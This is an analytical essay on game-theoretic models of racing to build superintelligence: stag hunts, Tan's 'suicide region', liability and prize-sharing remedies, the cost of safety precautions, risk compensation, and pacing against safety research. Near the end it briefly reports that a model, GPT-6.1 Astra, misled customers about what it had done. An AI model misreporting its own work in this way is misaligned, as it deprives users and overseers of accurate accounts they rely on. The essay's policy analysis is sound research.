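In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. It would pause only if it thought the chance of China building was below 10%, which means q, the chance that China also holds back, would have to be above 90%.

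Their payoff table makes restraint look much easier. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it believes there is even a 12% chance that its rival will too. The table is only an illustration, but it obscures the difficulty seen in the example with China.

Katzke and Futerman propose solving the problem of trust with verification, which would let each state see whether the other was keeping its word. They cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets as well. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to inspect than most AI, because a project to build it would look different from civilian work and no economy would depend on it yet. That is less convincing now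 that Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public and, with fewer safeguards, to approved organisations, so an inspector might struggle to tell which training runs were civilian.

### Those who still see a prisoner's dilemma

Papenhausen quotes two people who think a joint pause would fail. One, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in 2024 that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of months could be permanent. Each would be tempted to break an agreement and would expect the others to do the same, making any arms control "extremely unstable".

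Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. A country that had kept its promise not to build one would therefore have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the probability of doom was "well north of 50%".

Papenhausen replies that a player will hold back without the threat of retaliation if its own system is dangerous enough. The 50% figure would be right only if the catastrophe were no worse than winning is good. This answers Ash on whether a stable pause can exist, but not the worry about secret building, which is about q, the chance that the rival pauses. With W = L = 1 and D = 9, a player that put p at 30% should still pause if it thought its rival had at least a 26% chance of pausing, so secret building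 is a reason not to pause here only if cheating is very likely.

Some authors think the type of game depends on what governments do next. Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma without intervention. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) nevertheless groups Young with Katzke and Futerman as seeing a trust dilemma in which mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. These readings are compatible if an agreement can change the payoffs, for example by sharing the benefits of AGI or penalizing a country that speeds up.

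Mutual restraint could be stable even though companies are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) points out that people can race even when going fast is not in their own interest. Grace compares them to cities that rush to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Even perfectly rational companies could race in a stag hunt, because racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria.

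Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the prisoner's dilemma partly because they think racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, q depends partly on what the country itself does. A country that speeds up because it gives China only a 20% chance of pausing may lower that chance further, and China's response will then seem to confirm the country's estimate.

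## Work out what happens if the rival will deploy anyway

In the build-or-pause game, a player that is sure its rival will build should build too, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan bases a model on that case, with two states already racing towards AGI and each expecting the other to deploy if it waits.

### Leader and follower

Tan calls the player that deploys first the leader and the other the follower. Let V be the value of a safe system, S the share of V that goes to the follower, and I the leader's cost of entry. The leader expects

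(1 − p)(1 − S)V − pD − I

and the follower expects

(1 − p)SV − pD

The expected loss from catastrophe, pD, appears in both payoffs. A follower avoids the entry cost but still suffers the loss if the leader's deployment causes a catastrophe.

A player would rather lead than follow when the first payoff is larger than the second. Subtracting one from the other removes pD, which Tan calls the cancellation effect, and leaves (1 − p)(1 − 2S)V > I. A player therefore preempts once V is above

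I / [(1 − p)(1 − 2S)]

A player with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth 0. It would deploy only if the leader's payoff was positive, which means V has to be above

(I + pD) / [(1 − p)(1 − S)]

This is the break-even value, with the loss from catastrophe counted in full. Tan calls the gap between the two values the "suicide region". A player in this region expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first.

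The table sets the entry cost at 1 and gives the follower no share of the prize.

| p | D | V at which a player preempts | V at which deployment breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| 10% | 200 | 1.11 | 23.33 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 | 202 |

In the first row, if V is 2, the leader expects 1.8 from the prize, minus 2 for the danger and minus 1 for entry, which comes to −1.2. The follower expects −2. Leading is better by 0.8, so a player deploys.

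If V had started low and grown, somebody would have deployed earlier, when V reached 1.11. At that point the prize just offsets the loss from entering, and the leader and the follower both expect −2, so competition has eliminated the gain from going first.

### What a greater danger changes

Making the catastrophe ten times worse does nothing to the value at which a player preempts. It only raises the break-even value, so the suicide region gets wider. (Tan's proof subtracts the two values in the wrong order, which reverses the sign of the region's size, but the conclusion is right.)

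In the basic model, players are no keener to deploy when the catastrophe would be worse. The same deployments happen at the same time, but more of them have a negative expected value.

The probability of catastrophe, p, does affect the preemption value, though Tan gives it little emphasis. Increasing p from 10% to 50% raises that value from 1.11 to 2, because a leader whose system is more likely to fail is less likely to collect the prize. So believing that alignment is hard deters deployment a little if the belief is about p, but not at all if it is about D.

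The effect is weak when the prize is large. If second place gets nothing, a player preempts as long as p is below 1 − I/V. That threshold is 90% if the prize is 10 times the cost of entry, and 99% if it is 100 times the cost. I has to be money that a player can still save by not deploying, because only the leader pays it, although Tan describes it as a sunk cost. Two developers that have already built their systems may have very little left to save. If I is zero, any prize is enough to make a player preempt, unless catastrophe is certain.

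The formula also leaves out the loss of sovereignty for whoever comes second, which Tan stresses in the text. It sets the follower's payoff to zero if the leader's system is safe. If that payoff were −L instead, the preemption value would fall by L. At p = 10% and L = 1, it would be 0.11 instead of 1.11.

The suicide region does not always exist. Tan's condition for it contains V, although neither of the two values depends on V. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the correct condition, which is

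pD > IS/(1 − 2S)

If second place is worth nothing, there is a region whenever the expected loss is above zero. If the follower gets a quarter of the value and entry costs 1, there is a region only when the expected loss is above 0.5.

### Why danger can still restrain a race

Tan's algebra is compatible with that of Abraham and colleagues, who found that a large enough shared cost makes mutual restraint stable. In their payoff table, the shared cost also cancels when the rival accelerates, and it counts in full only when the rival goes slowly. Tan attributes the different conclusions to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's model treats the rival's acceleration as the default.

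A small extension of Tan's model covers both cases. Let q again be the probability that the rival holds back if the player does, and suppose that each gets 0 if neither deploys. With nothing for second place, the player should deploy only if V is above

(I + qpD)/(1 − p)

At q = 0 this is Tan's preemption value, and at q = 1 it is the break-even value. The shared loss counts in proportion to q, the player's confidence that its rival will wait.

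With V = 2, p = 10% and D = 20, a player should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to wait. With D = 200, that threshold falls to 4%. So a worse catastrophe can be a very strong deterrent, but it doesn't deter a player who is certain that its rival will deploy anyway. The suicide region is the range of prizes for which the game is a stag hunt. Tan has shown what happens in the bad equilibrium, but hasn't shown that players must end up in it.

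### Does waiting change what the rival does?

The same p appears in the leader's payoff and the follower's, which means that if a player waits, its rival deploys immediately and no more safely. But Tan also assumes that safety research lowers p over time. If the rival would deploy later instead, p would be lower by then, and the two losses would no longer cancel.

Suppose V is 2, D is 20 and p is 10% today, and the rival would deploy at a later date when p had dropped to 5%. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −1, against −1.2 for deploying now. Any drop of more than 4 percentage points would be enough to make waiting better. If D were 200, a drop of more than 0.4 points would do, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. (The difference works in the other direction if a player thinks its rival's system is the more dangerous one, which gives it what Tan calls a "saviour premium" for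 going first.)

Tan accepts that a rival may be unable to deploy soon. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival was far behind, the leader could ignore it and wait for the break-even value. But once the laggard saw that the leader was nearly ready, it might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is that far behind the other; their latest flagship models came out eight days apart.

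A rival that could deploy may choose not to. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm whose rival has just stopped development for good. Suppose another month of development would raise the firm's profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster. The firm would do better to stop as well, even though it could pull ahead unopposed. Its rival can foresee this, so once the danger passes a certain level, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will too. This depends on each firm seeing the other's decisions immediately. If firms learn of these decisions too slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium.

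In Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, firms can pause and restart. Here too, a firm can pause alone and benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. But if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys, it can build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

These results come from a race that is less harmful to lose than Tan's. A firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* keeps earning money from its existing technology, while Tan's follower is left with nothing. A state that expected to lose its sovereignty would have less reason to try stopping unilaterally.

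*Pause from Behind*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a laggard with no chance of winning should stop and make sure the leader knows it has stopped. The leader could then use some of its lead to work on safety, and the laggard would at least lose to a safer system. The argument fails if the laggard could get something useful from a second-rate system, or if it would rather see AI take over than see the leader win. In May 2026, the post's author added a note mostly withdrawing the argument. The author now thinks that AI might improve too abruptly for it to work, and that a short pause would not be nearly enough to solve alignment. The second reason amounts to a low r, because the leader's extra time does little for safety if a year's research hardly reduces the danger.

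Tan's game also ends at the first deployment, so going first prevents the rival's system from doing harm. Commercial releases have not stopped rivals from deploying. If the rival still deployed afterwards and the two systems failed independently, the chance of catastrophe would be 19% instead of 10%. With V at 2 and D at 20, a player would then expect about −3.2 from going first and −2 from staying out, even if the first to deploy kept the whole prize whenever both systems were safe.

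Tan's assumption is therefore most plausible when two rivals are at similar stages of development, cannot see each other's decisions and expect the first success to decide the outcome.

### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Tan mainly argues against the idea that AI rivals will deter each other as nuclear powers do. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not attack survives, so waiting is worth about 0. Here p is the chance that a first strike fails to destroy the enemy's arsenal and brings retaliation. With S at zero, the prize that would justify an attack has the same formula as the break-even value above. It rises with D, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. Tan argues that waiting does not keep a state safe in AI, because it suffers the leader's catastrophe too. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* (January 2026), a plain-language version of the argument,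 concludes that mutually assured destruction becomes only "a baseline condition".

However, waiting is safe in a nuclear standoff only if the other side waits too. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Papenhausen gives an example in which a state gets −2 by striking a peaceful enemy and 0 by refraining. If the enemy is going to strike, the state gets −4 by striking as well and −5 by refraining, since its own strike destroys some of the weapons aimed at it. This is a stag hunt, so nuclear peace also depends on each state believing that the other will refrain.

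Nuclear powers have a good reason for that belief, because each knows the other can retaliate. AI rivals lack that threat, as Ash objected, so their restraint has to come from somewhere else, such as fear of their own systems or an agreement both can check.

Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they don't change the payoffs. This conclusion follows only if each side remains sure that the other will deploy despite the agreement. For players who remain sure, Tan proposes changing the payoffs.

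### Making the leader liable

A penalty that only the leader pays would not cancel. Suppose a regulator makes the leader liable for an extra amount F if its system proves unsafe. With nothing for second place, the preemption value becomes

(I + pF)/(1 − p)

Setting F = D is enough to raise the preemption value to the original break-even value, although Tan concludes that the suicide region closes when F is 2D. At p = 10% and D = 20, a liability of 20 raises the preemption value from 1.11 to 3.33, and a liability of 40 raises it to 5.56, where the prize covers both players' expected losses. Deployment would then be best for the two players together, and Tan uses this as the standard for the proposal.

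The leader would still expect a net loss in both cases after the penalty. Liability makes players deploy later, but they still deploy because letting the rival go first would be worse.

Nobody can collect a fine after a catastrophe that ends the world. Tan therefore wants developers to post the money beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and to lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Tan writes that they lose it whether or not anything goes wrong, but the formula includes the loss only when the system fails. If uncertified deployment always forfeited the money, much less would be needed. At p = 10%, the collateral would be a fifth of D instead of twice D, or $20 billion instead of $200 billion for a survivable disaster that would cost each player $100 billion.

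Tan concedes that no company or state could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability is most useful against disasters that people would survive. A smaller liability would still delay deployment somewhat, but a developer that expected total dominance might think that worth losing the collateral.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give second place a larger share. The region closes when S is at least

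pD/(I + 2pD)

With D = 20 and an entry cost of 1, the follower's share has to be 40% at p = 10% and about 48% at p = 50%. These shares also delay deployment until it is best for both players together. The required share never exceeds half, however bad the catastrophe, so negotiators who disagreed about the danger could settle on an equal split. But under that split, nobody would gain by going first, even with a safe system, because the follower would get the same share without incurring the entry cost. Tan accepts this because the benefits of AI can be recovered after a delay.

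The players also have to believe the promise to share. If they agree on an equal split but think the winner is only 80% likely to honour it, second place is worth 40% in expectation, which is just enough at p = 10%. At p = 50%, they would need to be about 95% sure that the winner would honour it.

Tan suggests doing this through a windfall clause, a commitment by AI developers to give away much of any extremely large profits. In the original proposal, the money goes to good causes, not to the loser, so it reduces the pressure to race only to the extent that the loser values those causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) takes this into account. It uses a 2016 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which firms give up speed for safety and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster.

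Suppose firms consider a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, and the leading firm's advantage is such that it would choose a 60% risk of disaster. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well, so that they consider a donation only 20% as bad as a disaster, the leader can be more cautious and the risk falls to 28%. The leader is also better off, because its much greater chance of having any money outweighs what it gives away.

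Bova and colleagues find that firms have more to gain from joining an agreement when the race is more dangerous. A developer that believes everyone is in danger could therefore be more willing to sign, even if that belief would not stop it from deploying without an agreement. To get everyone to sign, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once all competitors have joined. They also find that firms would seldom want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. The winner might still not pay, and they acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

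Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies need an authority that can coerce the players, and no such authority exists above states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange for developers to share computing power and data, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. Developers would use it because finding and policing such deals themselves would cost more. The research would lower p, which would bring the break-even value down towards the preemption value.

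The scheme can close the region only if second place is worth something. If the follower gets nothing, the region shrinks as p falls but never fully closes. If the follower gets a tenth of the value, with D at 20 and an entry cost of 1, p has to fall to about 0.6% for the region to close. In the meantime, the deals would also make the developers more capable, which would bring deployment closer. Kapelko shows that the fund eventually closes the region if the research it pays for contributes little to capabilities, but somebody could deploy before it closes.

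## Add the price of safety

Tan's players choose only when to deploy. Real developers also choose how careful to be, and each precaution may slow them down or reduce their systems' performance. A belief that alignment is hard could therefore change how many precautions a developer takes, even if it doesn't stop the developer from racing.

### How careful a racing team chooses to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the race model that Bova and colleagues later used to study windfall clauses. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precautions, z, between 0 (none) and 1 (full). A team's score is its capability minus z, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability z and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' systems do no harm.

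Three numbers describe the race:

- n is the number of teams.
- μ (mu) is the spread of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and all values are equally likely. Full precautions cost one point, so if they take six months, μ = 1 means that differences in capability can put one team at most six months ahead of another.
- e is the enmity between teams. A team values its own safe system at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe system at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

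In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is more dangerous when teams do know.)

Suppose every team has chosen the same z, and one team considers reducing its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's system, worth z(1 − e) to the team on average, with its own, worth z. The team therefore gains zeε/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its system is now less likely to be safe, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

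ze/μ = 1/n, so z = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams take full precautions and there is no disaster. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses z = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. A team that cut z to 0.4 would win about 60% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.24. If both took full precautions, each would get 0.5, but either could then do better by taking fewer precautions.

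With five teams instead of two, z falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If there are two teams and e is 0.5, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Enmity also depends on how bad the disaster is. In the terms of the build-or-pause game, a team loses W + L if a rival wins instead of it, and W + D if a disaster happens instead. Enmity is the first loss divided by the second:

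e = (W + L)/(W + D)

If W and L are both 1, raising D from 1 to 3 lowers e from 1 to 0.5. With two teams and μ = 1, that cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. In Tan's model, D made no difference to a player that was sure its rival would deploy. D matters here because a team's precautions reduce the danger whenever that team wins. A developer that would never drop out of the race might still race more carefully if it feared the catastrophe more.

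### What changes if alignment is harder

The paper assumes that full precautions always work and always cost one point. Two extensions, which are not in the paper, relax these assumptions.

The first lowers every team's chance of success by the same factor. If that factor is a half, a winner with precautions z has a safe system with probability z/2. This halves both the value of winning more often and the safety a team gives up by cutting precautions, so teams still choose z = μ/(en). With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, that choice is 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

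The second extension doubles the speed a team loses by taking full precautions. A team that cuts z by ε now moves ahead by 2ε, which has the same effect as halving μ. Teams choose z = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is again 75%. In general, if full precautions slow a team by k points, teams choose z = μ/(ken).

The total danger is the same in both cases, but the first belief doesn't change the teams' behaviour, while the second makes them halve their precautions.

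The LessWrong post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* derives a more general rule that explains the difference. A developer should move resources from safety to speed if the percentage fall in its chance of a safe system, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is less than e, the share of value it would lose if its rival won. In the original example, cutting z from 0.50 to 0.49 lowers the chance of a safe system by 2% and raises the chance of winning by about 2%. The ratio is 1, the same as e, so the team has no reason to make the cut. Halving everyone's chance of success doesn't change either percentage. If precautions take twice the resources, the same cut raises the chance of winning by about 4%, which halves the ratio, so the team makes the cut.

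The cancellation therefore depends on harder alignment reducing every team's chance of success by the same proportion. If it instead took 20 percentage points off every team's chance, each point of precautions would raise that chance by a larger percentage, and teams would choose z = 0.7.

| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | Precautions chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 50% |
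| Every chance of success halved | 50% | 75% |
| Full precautions cost twice as much speed | 25% | 75% |
| Every chance of success 20 points lower | 70% | 50% |

A developer that thinks precautions can still make up for the extra danger therefore has a reason to take more of them.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

A developer that can't make a powerful system safe enough may deploy a weaker one, or wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice for two states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster. A state that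 reaches the third level can deploy safely. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e and a disaster lowers it by 1, where e is less than 1.

If the most powerful version becomes safer, a state that would have held back may deploy it. Economists call this risk compensation. The usual example is a driver who goes faster because the car is safer.

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the leader is at the second level and the laggard at the first. Enmity is 0.3, and a version one step below a state's best carries a 5% risk of disaster. The paper presents the results as graphs, and the last column below is a new calculation from the same settings. The calculation uses the least dangerous equilibrium where the game has several.

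| Risk of deploying the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy their most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 10% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | 17% |

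Safety research that lowered the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% would therefore make a disaster about four times as likely. It would reduce the risk by 6 percentage points each time a state deploys that version, but neither state was deploying it when the risk was 22%.

Enmity can reverse this result. With the same settings but an enmity of 0.6, both states deploy their most powerful version immediately, even when that version carries a 22% risk, and the overall risk is 24%. Reducing that 22% risk to 16% lowers the overall risk to 17%, because the states were already taking the largest risk available to them. Stafford and colleagues find that more enmity never makes the race safer, but makes safety research more likely to help.

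Risk compensation outweighs the direct gain when states have been holding back and an improvement is large enough to tempt them but too small to make the technology nearly harmless.

Bad news about safety has the opposite effect. Suppose the true risk of the most powerful version is 22%, but both states think it is 16%. At an enmity of 0.3 they deploy it, and the race ends in disaster 24% of the time. If they learn the truth, they hold back and the chance of disaster falls to 4%. At an enmity of 0.6, the same news changes nothing, because the laggard waits only if both states think the risk is above about 30%. A warning that alignment is hard can therefore be very useful, unless the rivals are too hostile to act on it.

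The side that is behind in a race is often more reckless. Stafford and colleagues find that a capable state that has fallen behind a bitter rival may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand, and become more careful if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, which offered a chance to catch up.

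### How much risk compensation to expect

Risk compensation can occur even when a lab has no rival. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a single lab choosing how capable a system to deploy. The lab values a catastrophe at 0, life without AI at 1, and a safe system of capability C at 1 + C. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety research, so it falls with C and rises with S. (Here e is the constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) The lab's best choice is C = S − 1.

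With S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. If safety research doubles to S = 4, the lab chooses C = 3 and the chance of survival drops to 47%. The lab is better off by its own standards, because it has accepted more danger in return for a much more capable system.

But if C could not go above 1, the lab could not trade the extra safety for a higher C, and doubling S would raise the chance of survival to 78%. The post uses this to explain why racing drivers, who can win a race with a slightly faster car, seem to respond to safer cars by taking more risks, while airlines seem to do so much less because passengers gain little from a recklessly flown plane.

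Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a similar limit in a 2022 model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others. Competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because companies respond to the breakthrough by deploying riskier systems. Once companies reach a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed, further safety research reduces the danger. A breakthrough can increase the total danger only under restrictive assumptions, which Modeling Cooperation considers "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The large increase in the table above also depends on states having only a few versions to choose from, which allows a small improvement to cause a sudden jump in risk.

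A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI developers weren't holding back much, so safety research had little restraint to undo. The post's author largely agreed but thought this could change. Developers now hold back somewhat more. A better alignment method might have let OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra instead of cancelling it, and better safeguards might let Anthropic offer everyone a more dangerous model.

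Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when safety research becomes more productive, labs speed up and offset part of the reduction in risk. In the model, three labs each put 5% of their computing power into safety research and choose how much to put into capability research. They initially choose 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure that Gan takes from a scenario and treats as the top of a range. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept capability research at 50%, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise it to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%.

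Less productive safety research also makes the labs go faster. If its productivity falls by a quarter, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 89%. A month's delay now adds too little safety to justify falling behind. Believing that alignment is hard because safety research achieves little (a low r) can therefore speed up a race that is already under way.

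Requiring more safety work has limits too. If every lab in Gan's model had to spend 25% on safety, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would be 54%. A rule that also set a common pace could reduce it to 4%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

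### Computing power and the safety tax

Some proposals would slow AI by making computing power scarcer or more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that this can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Their developers buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. Three numbers determine the result:

- α is how strongly safety responds to computing power spent on it.
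- β is how strongly performance responds.
- θ is how quickly a system becomes harder to make safe as its performance improves. Jensen and colleagues use it to measure the safety tax.

If a developer doubles its spending on both, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds fall by 29% if θ is 2 but rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. Among identical developers, more expensive computing power therefore makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. If θ is lower than α/β, developers that have to cut back lose more safety from spending less on it than they gain from having weaker systems.

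Jensen and colleagues also let developers disagree about how expensive safety is. It seems sensible to subsidize the one that thinks safety is harder, because it spends more on precautions. When only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree strongly, this is indeed better than subsidizing its rival. But a subsidy for a developer that is only somewhat more worried often increases the danger, because its rival cuts corners to keep up. (These results come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, not from a general proof.)

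*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may let them work on safety as well as speed. In that case, limiting computing power could raise the risk.

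### Does safety really cost speed?

All of these models assume that safety work slows development, at least beyond some point. Tan calls this slowdown an "alignment tax" and cites reports of major labs closing their safety teams as evidence that developers are trying to avoid it. But the closures don't show how much the teams' work slowed development, because a company might have moved the work elsewhere or thought that it achieved little.

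*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and argues that fierce competition should encourage firms to prevent many types of accident. But it also cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that those tests take time the firms would rather save.

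GPT-6.1 Astra had faults of the first kind. Customers don't want a model that misleads them about what it has done, so fixing this improves both the product and its alignment. Similarly, Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy unsafe self-driving cars. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. In such cases the safety tax may be close to zero or negative.

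The price of safety is probably higher for precautions against rare catastrophes. A customer can notice a model's false report within minutes, but is unlikely to notice that a developer skipped a month of tests for a failure that has never happened. The developer would also pay for those tests, while its rivals would share the benefit.

Governments may also overestimate what they gain by reducing safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lowering safety standards to adopt AI faster could weaken the American military, because unreliable systems would make mistakes and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but a state that accepted its argument would put k much lower for military systems.

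Progress in capabilities also does not always reduce safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that such progress can increase a developer's safety budget. Redwood Research thinks a trade-off between safety and usefulness describes a reasonable but rushed developer well. It is a poor description when a precaution's political feasibility depends on more than how much the precaution reduces usefulness.

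OpenAI lost only weeks by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, while some researchers want years for alignment. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the effect of slowing down for safety depends on how large the delay is relative to the spread of capability among rivals. If rivals are usually as close as Anthropic and OpenAI were in November, μ is small, and even a few weeks of extra testing could lose a developer the lead.

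## Add time: rising danger and safety research

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, before the race starts. Real developers can slow down one year and speed up the next, while both the danger and the understanding of how to control it grow. In September 2026, Amodei asked developers to advance capabilities no faster than safety research can keep up with, which he called pacing the frontier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published later that month, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them to.

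### A race against safety research

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is its total past progress. If time is measured in years, one unit of capability is a year's progress at full speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. At g = 0.5, a year of safety research makes half a year of full-speed progress safe.

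The safety line is the level that safety research has reached. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below it. Above the line, the hazard λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, given that it hasn't happened yet. This hazard may grow as the firm gets further above the line. Even if the firm pauses, the danger lasts until safety research catches up, because the system that crossed the line still exists.

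Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. (These differ from the α and β of Jensen and colleagues.) If α is 0.15 and β is 0.05, a firm that advances alone for a year at full speed raises its own profit by roughly 15% and lowers its rival's by 5%. If both advance, each firm's profit rises by roughly 10%.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm always goes at full speed. A pacing firm races up to the safety line and then advances along it at speed g, as long as its rival is level with it. If one firm is behind, it races to close the gap, while the leader decides when to slow down and let the other firm catch up. If both are slightly above the line, they pause until safety research catches up.

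### The three regions

With a constant hazard above the line, the main result is:

| Hazard λ | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Is racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | No | Yes |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Yes | No |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that pace together with two that race together, starting level on the line. Let δ (delta) be the rate at which firms discount future profits. Pacing firms' profits grow at g(α − β) a year with no danger, so each unit of current profit is worth

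1/[δ − g(α − β)]

Racing firms' profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would. Racing is worth

1/[δ + λ − (α − β)]

When λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), pacing is worth at least as much as the payoff a firm can guarantee itself by racing, whatever its rival does. If λ is lower, racing guarantees the firm more than pacing would give it, so permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium.

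The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race regardless. Suppose the firm has a small lead and is on the line. By slowing to speed g, it avoids the danger until its rival catches up, but its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α. The rival's progress reduces the firm's profit equally either way, so β drops out. Slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α. A firm without a lead could not avoid the danger even briefly, because its rival would cross the line anyway.

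In the middle region, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader on the safety line gets 0.345 per unit of current profit by racing. If it instead slows until its rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if both then race and 0.370 if both then pace (the 0.370 is a new calculation from the paper's formula).

In the bottom region, racing is the only one of the two strategies that survives, but this is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Each can see and respond to the other's moves, so neither needs to fear that the other will exploit its restraint for long. Racing is a problem because the firms' profits leave out most of the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

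If the hazard grows with distance above the line, the same cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the line as valuable as it is under the growing hazard. More patient firms have a higher effective hazard because they give more weight to the dangerous years late in the race, so patience makes pacing more attractive.

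### When firms can respond to past behaviour

The table covers strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the safety line. Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame-perfect equilibria, in which firms may respond to anything that has happened but can make only threats they would want to carry out.

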